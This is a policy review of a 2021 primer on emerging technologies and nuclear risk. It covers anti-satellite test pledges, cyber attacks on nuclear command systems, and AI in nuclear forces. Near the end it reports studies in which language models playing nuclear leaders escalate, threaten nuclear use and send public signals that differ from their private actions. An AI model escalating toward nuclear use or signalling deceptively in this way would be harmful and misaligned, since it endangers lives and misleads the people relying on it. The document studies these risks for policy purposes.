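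He cites three earlier tests, in which China destroyed a weather satellite at 850 km in 2007, the United States destroyed a reconnaissance satellite at 250 km in 2008, and India destroyed a satellite at 282 km in 2019. At 250 km, thin air drags most fragments down fairly soon, but at 850 km many stay up for decades. According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, the Chinese test made more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* warns that debris could even damage nuclear command and control, so a peacetime test can threaten the same equipment as a deliberate attack.

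Russia carried out a destructive anti-satellite test in November 2021, eight months after the primer appeared (Patton, 2022, *Ban on Destructive ASAT Tests Announced by U.S*). The crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their return craft, and the United States called the strike "dangerous and irresponsible", DefenceTalk reports. In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct destructive direct-ascent tests. The promise was voluntary, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that no international law forbade such tests.

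That December the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to encourage other countries to do the same. China and Russia voted against and India abstained, according to SpaceNews (2023), so of the four countries that had carried out destructive tests, only the United States supported the resolution. Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests* had already reported in October 2022 that none of the six countries that had followed the United States in making the pledge had demonstrated such a weapon.

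All 27 EU members later joined the United States in committing not to test direct-ascent anti-satellite systems. European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* reports that their commitment is not legally binding and that they see it as a first step towards a binding agreement. By about 2025, the Secure World Foundation counted 37 countries besides the United States that had made the commitment, more than two-thirds of them in the EU. European governments did what Futter had asked of them on this issue, although the United States had acted first.

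The promise spread partly because it concerns an act rather than a type of object. Russia and China had proposed a treaty on weapons in space, and the United States opposed it without offering an alternative. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how the United States and its allies then stopped arguing over which objects count as weapons and began to talk about responsible behaviour. Which objects count is hard to settle, because an interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can often hit a satellite in low orbit too. When the United States shot down a satellite in 2008, it used a missile from its Aegis defence system. Futter's more ambitious suggestion, a ban on *deploying* direct-ascent weapons, would therefore raise the question of missile defence, and no such ban has followed the one on tests.

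The promise was easy to accept because it is narrow, but that also limits how much it reduces nuclear risk. A government can keep it and still own the missiles, and can practise by firing them at an empty point in space. The promise does not cover jamming, lasers, hacking or weapons already in orbit, which are the likelier threats to early-warning satellites. In the body of his paper, Futter raises the idea of a moratorium on *attacking* certain satellites, such as those that give nuclear warning, but he leaves it out of the numbered recommendation. Such a moratorium would have been harder to negotiate than a test ban, but it addresses the danger he describes more directly.

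### Disabling and enabling attacks

Futter uses the term *computer network operations* for what most people call cyber operations. The targets include software, hardware, the data that nuclear systems rely on, and the people who operate those systems.

A *disabling* attack stops a weapon or warning system from working, or makes its owner doubt that it will work. An *enabling* attack causes a launch or an explosion. Futter expects states to be more interested in disabling attacks and non-state groups in enabling ones, presumably because a state at risk of retaliation would benefit if an enemy's missile failed but suffer terribly if it launched, whereas a terrorist group might want a launch. Attackers could also worsen a crisis, for instance by spreading false reports online while leaders are trying to work out what is happening.

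Nuclear command networks are almost certainly *air-gapped*, meaning that they have no connection to outside networks. This makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. An attacker could still get in through equipment and software from suppliers, through information brought in from outside, or by deceiving staff. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Futter writes that it is thought to have crossed an air gap. A command network would presumably have stronger protection than an enrichment plant. A system's exposure depends on how much it relies on digital software, how well its owner guards it and how completely it is separated from outside networks.

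The victim of an attack may not be able to tell quickly or confidently who is responsible, which specialists call the *attribution problem*. Investigators may need weeks to trace an intrusion, but a leader in a nuclear crisis may have only minutes. The leader would naturally suspect the state they are already confronting, even if a third country or a criminal group was responsible, or a faulty update caused the failure.

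### Left of launch

*Left of launch* operations use computer attacks or other non-kinetic means to keep a missile from firing, or to make it explode or miss. The name refers to a timeline that runs from left to right, where anything that stops a missile before it is fired lies to the left of the launch. Futter reports that American planners combine these operations with interception after launch in "full spectrum missile defence". He has four objections.

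The attacker has to break in and plant malware before the missile is used, perhaps years before. This turns a defensive task into a pre-emptive one, and the owner may discover the malware. If the chance of discovery were 5 per cent a year, to use an invented figure, it would reach about 40 per cent over ten years. The chance probably also rises at the worst time, because engineers check their systems most carefully when they fear war.

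An intruder in a nuclear computer system may also cause unintended effects by reaching the wrong system or affecting the intended one in the wrong way. Futter worries most about weapons on high alert, which leave little time to correct an error. If the system's owner found the intrusion during a crisis, they could take it for the start of an attack.

His third objection is about uncertainty. A rival can roughly assess interceptors, plan around them and perhaps build enough missiles to overcome them, but outsiders cannot assess malware this way or tell whom it is meant for. The owner cannot reassure rivals either, because describing the weakness would let them repair it. So a state with no such capability may still face an opponent who assumes that it has one.

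Finally, a rival may see these operations as a cheaper and more practical way to disarm it than bombing its silos, or as a threat meant to coerce it. A cautious attacker would hesitate to rely in a war on code that nobody can test against the real target. But a cautious rival would also hesitate to assume that the code will fail, so it may build more weapons or loosen its controls over them even if the capability is of little use to the attacker.

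Futter says less about the appeal of disabling missiles by attacking their computer systems. A missile that never launches scatters no debris and does not have to be intercepted. A government might accept the risks of such an attack against a small arsenal such as North Korea's. Futter notes that the United States may already have tried this against North Korean missiles, though few details are public. The same operation would be far more dangerous against Russia or China, which could retaliate with whatever weapons still worked.

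### AI as a hacker

Futter also imagined AI helping to find or create weaknesses in sensitive nuclear systems, and machine learning then helping to run a campaign of manipulation against those systems. Both ideas were speculative in 2021. By 2026, AI systems were finding serious flaws in widely used software, including some that human experts had missed for years.

This evidence comes from ordinary systems, and success against common software does not show that an AI could break into a nuclear command network, which is separate from the internet, closely guarded, and often old and unusual. It does suggest that finding weaknesses now takes less work by skilled people, for defenders as well as attackers. AI could also complicate any agreement between governments if it broke into a system that no person had decided to attack.

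### Recommendation 5 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In recommendation 5, Futter wants influential Europeans to propose that Moscow and Washington, and perhaps other nuclear powers, agree to a moratorium on using computer network operations to target each other's nuclear command and control. He suggests promoting it at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. Futter does not say whether the ban would cover spying on these networks. It is also unclear whether malware in a missile's guidance system would count as an attack on command and control, so some left-of-launch operations might escape the ban.

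The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty came closest to such a promise in 2022. They review the treaty about every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, quotes a draft in which the five recognised nuclear powers would have promised to reduce vulnerabilities from new technologies and "cyber capacities" affecting nuclear weapons, and to refrain from related actions that could increase nuclear risks. The second promise, read honestly, would rule out most tampering with another state's nuclear command.

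Williams attributes the sentence to the final draft, the United Nations' *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), but the list of risk-reduction commitments in that draft contains a weaker one. It would have committed the five only to more dialogue on several subjects, including "the potential implications of emerging technologies". The stronger sentence may come from an earlier version. The negotiations certainly weakened other passages. *2022 NPT Review Conference* (Burroughs, 2022) shows that a promise not to threaten nuclear use for coercion or blackmail became one about avoiding "inflammatory rhetoric".

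The final draft mentioned cybersecurity in passages urging each state to protect its own nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. Futter wanted states to leave each other's command systems alone, which is a different commitment. In any case, Russia blocked the document over its references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied.

At the next conference, in April and May 2026, the dispute over new technology centred on AI. An early revision of the draft called for human control of nuclear weapons at all times and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that the third revision, issued on 21 May, replaced these calls with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". That revision also merely invited the nuclear powers to "explore voluntary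 measures" against strategic risks.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. IndepthNews (2026) says that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that all five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. Both could be true, since Russia could have objected alone to the AI language and still joined the others in removing those commitments.

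The conference then failed too, mainly over a passage about Iran. It was the third failure in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) judged that even the abandoned draft would have weakened earlier promises. The next review is in 2031, and its first preparatory meeting is in 2028, so the review process will not produce a moratorium soon.

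UN talks on computer security have dealt with more general rules. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on voluntary norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. That norm does not easily cover a military command network, and none of the 2015 norms singles out nuclear command and control. A successor group reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and in July 2025 a working group open to all UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum. The EU and its members set out in November 2024 how they think international law applies to computer operations, but their statement was also much less specific than the joint promise on satellite tests.

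### A promise that nobody can check

Any country with good tracking equipment can tell when a state breaks a promise not to test anti-satellite weapons. Infrared sensors detect the launch and show where it came from, and radars in several countries follow the fragments, so the state that fired could hardly deny it.

An intruder in a computer network tries to leave no such signs. The victim may never notice, or may keep quiet to avoid revealing a weakness or the method of detection. Williams notes that arms control has usually relied on counting things, and that "digital capabilities cannot be so easily 'counted'". Inspectors cannot inspect a country's stock of malware. They could look for intrusions only by examining its most secret networks, and what they learned there would be useful to an attacker. Even a proven intrusion might not show whether the intruder meant to spy or to disrupt,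 because an agency that breaks in to read messages often gains much of the access it would need to disrupt them.

Nuclear powers already make promises that nobody can verify. Under the United Nations text of the 2022 draft, they would have agreed to maintain their practice of not aiming nuclear weapons at any state. No outsider can see where a missile is aimed, and its crew can change the target quickly. But nuclear powers give up little by making that promise, while a moratorium on intrusions would require their intelligence agencies to give up a great deal.

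Such a moratorium could still do some good without inspections. Government officials and lawyers could cite it when someone proposed a risky operation, which matters most in states where they can say no. A government that found an intruder in its systems would also have a recognised reason to call the other government before acting. Both sides would have an interest in keeping the moratorium, because a leader who has lost contact with the missile crews cannot order them to hold fire.

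That shared interest would be weakest if one side believed that war was coming and that it could disarm the other in a single blow, which is also when the promise would be most needed. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a warning, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining. A false sense of safety would be dangerous, so a state should guard its networks as carefully after signing a moratorium as before.

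Governments could also make the promise easier to keep by sending nuclear orders and warnings over networks that carry nothing else. An opponent in a conventional war would then have less reason to attack those networks.

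## Artificial intelligence and automation in nuclear forces

Futter expects artificial intelligence to make nuclear forces safer in some respects and more dangerous in others, and he wants the EU to lead a campaign against autonomous nuclear-armed delivery systems. Governments have mostly discussed promising that a human will decide whether to launch. Neither measure addresses the use of AI that has spread fastest since 2021, analysing information and drafting advice for the people who make that decision.

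### Rules, learning and language models

Futter defines AI as software that can perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. In 2021 most of the AI in nuclear systems followed "if-then" rules that programmers had written in advance, such as alerting the crew if a sensor registers a certain kind of heat source. Engineers preferred such programs because they are predictable. Futter describes automation as the application of AI to particular tasks, ranging from devices that repeat one action to machines that pursue a goal in changing surroundings.

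He then divides AI into a "narrow" kind, limited by its programming and the problem it has to solve, and a "general" kind, which learns from data and then makes decisions. He warns readers not to confuse the second with artificial general intelligence, the idea of a superintelligent machine. His division still departs from common usage, in which "narrow" and "general" describe how many kinds of task a system can do, not whether it learns from data. A program that has learned from thousands of satellite photographs to recognise missile launchers is narrow because it can do nothing else. Most learning systems in 2021 were narrow in this sense. This matters for safety because the unpredictability that worries Futter comes from learning, so a narrow system can have it too.

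Futter lists several obstacles to wider use of AI in nuclear forces. Machine learning systems need a lot of data, and for some nuclear tasks there is very little. For example, there are no recordings of a large missile attack to train a warning system on. The data must also be kept secure, and users may not understand how the software reached its answer.

Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, get around part of the first obstacle. An analyst can ask one to summarise intelligence or compare military options without training it for that job, although the answer may not be good. AI agents use other software to carry out a series of steps, often without a person approving each one. The primer covers neither language models nor agents, and was published 20 months before ChatGPT, which introduced most officials to language models.

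### Four uses in nuclear forces

The first of the four main uses of AI that Futter identifies is warning and decision support, where some automation dates from the cold war. Better software could detect a launch sooner and with more confidence, giving leaders more time and making a mistaken response less likely. But even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack is under way in one of every 100,000 sensor checks. Suppose also that the software detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 peaceful checks. In a million checks it would raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real.

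AI could also help find mobile missiles and submarines. A submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within 100 km of its last known position after ten hours, an area of more than 31,000 square km, and after 20 hours that area is four times as large. An attacker therefore has to follow it almost continuously, which means sifting sensor data faster than people can. The same tools could help inspectors verify an arms control agreement, but the danger is that states could lose a secure second strike. Specialists disagree about how close this is, and Futter refers readers to John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, who argued in 2016 that British missile submarines would remain protected.

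Some cruise missiles already guide themselves by comparing the ground beneath them with stored maps or images. More capable software could let a missile respond to its surroundings after launch. The added accuracy could let a government destroy a bridge without using a nuclear warhead, but it would also make conventional strikes on missile silos easier.

The last use is in autonomous delivery vehicles. The main example is Poseidon, or Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo powered by a small reactor, which could let Russia retaliate without getting past American missile defences. Futter adds that future vehicles might wait near their targets, as the Israeli Harpy drone circles until it detects an enemy radar. He notes that this would create serious command and control problems. A commander might be unable to contact a nuclear weapon waiting under the sea to recall it or confirm that it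 was still working properly.

All four uses would also give an opponent something to attack. Futter mentions false signals, hacking and *data poisoning*, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from. He expects the risk to grow as the software becomes more sophisticated.

### Automation bias and the trust gap

Futter mentions two opposite problems to explain why human oversight is a "double-edged sword". *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust information from a machine too readily. The *trust gap* occurs when people reject good information because they cannot see how the machine produced it.

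Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a person is *in the loop* if the weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person *on the loop* can stop the weapon but does not have to approve what it does. Both terms describe what a person has the power to do, not how well they will judge. In the warning example, an officer with automation bias would pass on all 100 false alarms, and an officer with no trust in the software would dismiss the 10 real attacks along with the false alarms, though both officers would be in the loop. Telling crews to be more sceptical makes them less likely to pass on false alarms but more likely to dismiss real attacks.

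An officer can improve on a machine's judgment only with enough time and an independent reason to doubt it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, partly because it showed only five missiles and ground radar did not confirm them. If AI also processed the radar data and wrote the intelligence summary, an officer in Petrov's position might see the same mistake in several sources.

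### Recommendation 3 and autonomous delivery

In recommendation 3, Futter asks the EU to "take the lead in seeking to ban autonomous nuclear-armed delivery systems". He thought a ban had some chance because every nuclear-armed state seemed determined to keep humans in the loop, except Russia with its Poseidon system. He also wants European experts to keep briefing policymakers on AI, and elsewhere suggests involving the private companies that develop much of it.

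Futter concedes that the ban would probably need a very narrow definition. An ordinary ballistic missile also steers itself to its target, and its crew cannot recall it after launch, so a workable ban would need a different criterion, such as a vehicle's freedom to choose its target or the moment of attack. Poseidon might fall outside that definition if it only follows a planned route to a city that a commander has chosen. A ban on all uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles that can wait for long periods would be more likely to cover it, and inspectors could check size and propulsion more easily than software.

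EU institutions had already taken positions on autonomous weapons in general. In September 2018 the European Parliament called for negotiations on a legally binding ban on lethal weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In 2021 the EU barred the European Defence Fund from funding their development, with an exception for some defensive systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024, however, exempts systems for purely military use. These measures give the EU little influence over Russian torpedoes because they concern what the EU itself funds and regulates.

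Russia has continued to develop Poseidon. In October 2025 Putin announced a test in which the torpedo ran on its reactor, and days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine reportedly designed to carry it. Neither event put the weapon into service, since a new submarine still needs sea trials. If the United States ever gets the treaty it wants covering Russia's novel weapons, that will probably do more to limit Poseidon than an EU campaign, because the United States can offer limits on its own weapons in return.

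### The promise of human control

A government could promise that only a human will order a nuclear launch and still deploy Poseidon, an autonomous torpedo, since a president could give the order to launch it. A state could also give up autonomous torpedoes but let software decide when to fire ordinary missiles. Most diplomacy has dealt with the launch order. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, collects the statements, of which these are the most important.

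| Date | Governments | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | Its nuclear weapons, through "human political control", whatever use it makes of AI |
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
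| May 2026 | United States | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| May 2026 | Russia | Nuclear weapons generally, where human judgement plays "a decisive role" |

Pakistan also supports the principle, leaving Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states without such a statement. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, write that the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping echoes the three Western governments' paper. But the agreement is narrower because it omits the word "informing", which would cover warning systems and intelligence analysis, where militaries are most likely to use AI.

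The wider wording is also vague. An officer who reads a language model's summary is involved, but may not control much. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity on what governments mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". Russia has cited this vagueness as a reason to keep terms such as "meaningful human control" out of international agreements.

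In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS in Singapore, notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

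The resolution that three governments voted against in 2025 asked more of them than the promise of human control they had made in 2022. It covered whole command systems and urged nuclear powers to publish policies for putting human control into practice. The United States also objected to international rules on AI more broadly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's statement on a companion resolution, which warned against "a global governance regime" for the technology. Their votes suggest that the three governments prefer to interpret the promise themselves. The votes also make it hard for the EU to lead on the subject, because France is its only nuclear-armed member and EU foreign policy generally requires unanimity.

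The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

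Bessent's version covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, so it is much broader than what Biden and Xi affirmed. But it is weaker on what the human must do, since "involved" could mean little more than present, and Bessent did not say what makes an operation "major". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Without a text, officials in either country cannot hold the other to specific wording.

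### Advice from machines

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the focus on launch orders hides a harder problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that a decision to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long process of monitoring, planning and consultation. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them.

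An error in one of these systems can spread to others. If an assessment depended on 20 pieces of software in turn, each correct 99 per cent of the time and failing independently, all 20 would be correct only 82 per cent of the time. Real systems include cross-checks, which improve the odds, but systems built on the same AI model may fail together. Leaders may not know that AI contributed to what they are reading, so Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also worries about AI agents, because specifying everything an agent must not do is harder than giving it a task.

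Much of this is compatible with Futter, who recognised automation bias and expected AI to spread through warning and planning. Shanahan also sees benefits in warning, verification and weapon safety. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly recommends AI for tasks such as predictive maintenance while urging governments to limit its riskier uses. The main difference is that Shanahan looks for danger beyond the uses in nuclear operations that Futter covers. A policymaker who regulated all of those uses would still miss an intelligence office that used a chatbot to summarise reports on an opponent's troops.

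Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Six months later the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. The statement, quoted in Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), refers to analysing large streams of data, which is the indirect influence Shanahan described, and does not mention launch decisions.

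### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models make nuclear decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, and the available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

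The models showed little of the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that many scholars attribute to human leaders, although full-scale strategic attacks were rare. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. No model ever gave in or withdrew, and under pressure they at most reduced the violence. Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a time limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games and a third of its timed ones.

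These results come from only 12 games per model against its rivals, in scenarios Payne designed to put the players under pressure. All the players were models, so the games cannot show whether people would have been more careful. A model playing a president in a game that someone must win may also behave differently from one that drafts options for a real president. Developers have since released stronger models.

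A much larger test produced milder results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the rate at which models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and was also the model most likely to choose no escalation.

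Jensen and colleagues posed single questions, whereas Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns, so the two results do not contradict each other. For a military adviser, the most worrying finding in the larger study may be how inconsistent the answers were. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. A planner who asked once would see one confident recommendation and would not know that a second try might produce a different one.

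### Would leaders hand over the decision?

Leaders want to keep power over their most important weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will decide on nuclear war. These are good reasons to doubt the most alarming scenario, in which a leader lets a machine decide, and they support Futter's calm about it. They do not address Shanahan's concern that a leader could keep the decision but make it on bad information.

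Leaders may also have a reason to give up some control. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the leader making it could still back down and would be foolish not to. Automating the response removes the option to back down. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, often called the "dead hand", to help ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible, using a survey experiment in which Putin threatens a nuclear strike. Some respondents also read that Russian AI would launch the strike automatically if it detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Payne summarises the findings as evidence that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

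A survey about an imaginary crisis cannot show how a government would react, and a leader could bluff about automation. Even a bluff would be dangerous, because an opponent who believed it would have to worry that any false alarm could start a war. The experiment weakens the assumption that self-interest alone will keep humans in charge, and strengthens the case for a clear promise to keep them there.

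Governments can reduce some of these risks without waiting for one another. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, called for fail-safe reviews, in which a nuclear-armed state examines its own forces and warning systems for ways that an accident, a false alarm or an intruder could lead to nuclear use. Kimball proposes keeping AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and not using AI to select nuclear targets. A government could adopt both proposals in secret, so they would do little to reassure an opponent, but they would protect against the government's own mistakes. A review would also have to include the conventional intelligence systems that Shanahan worries about, which are outside the nuclear network.
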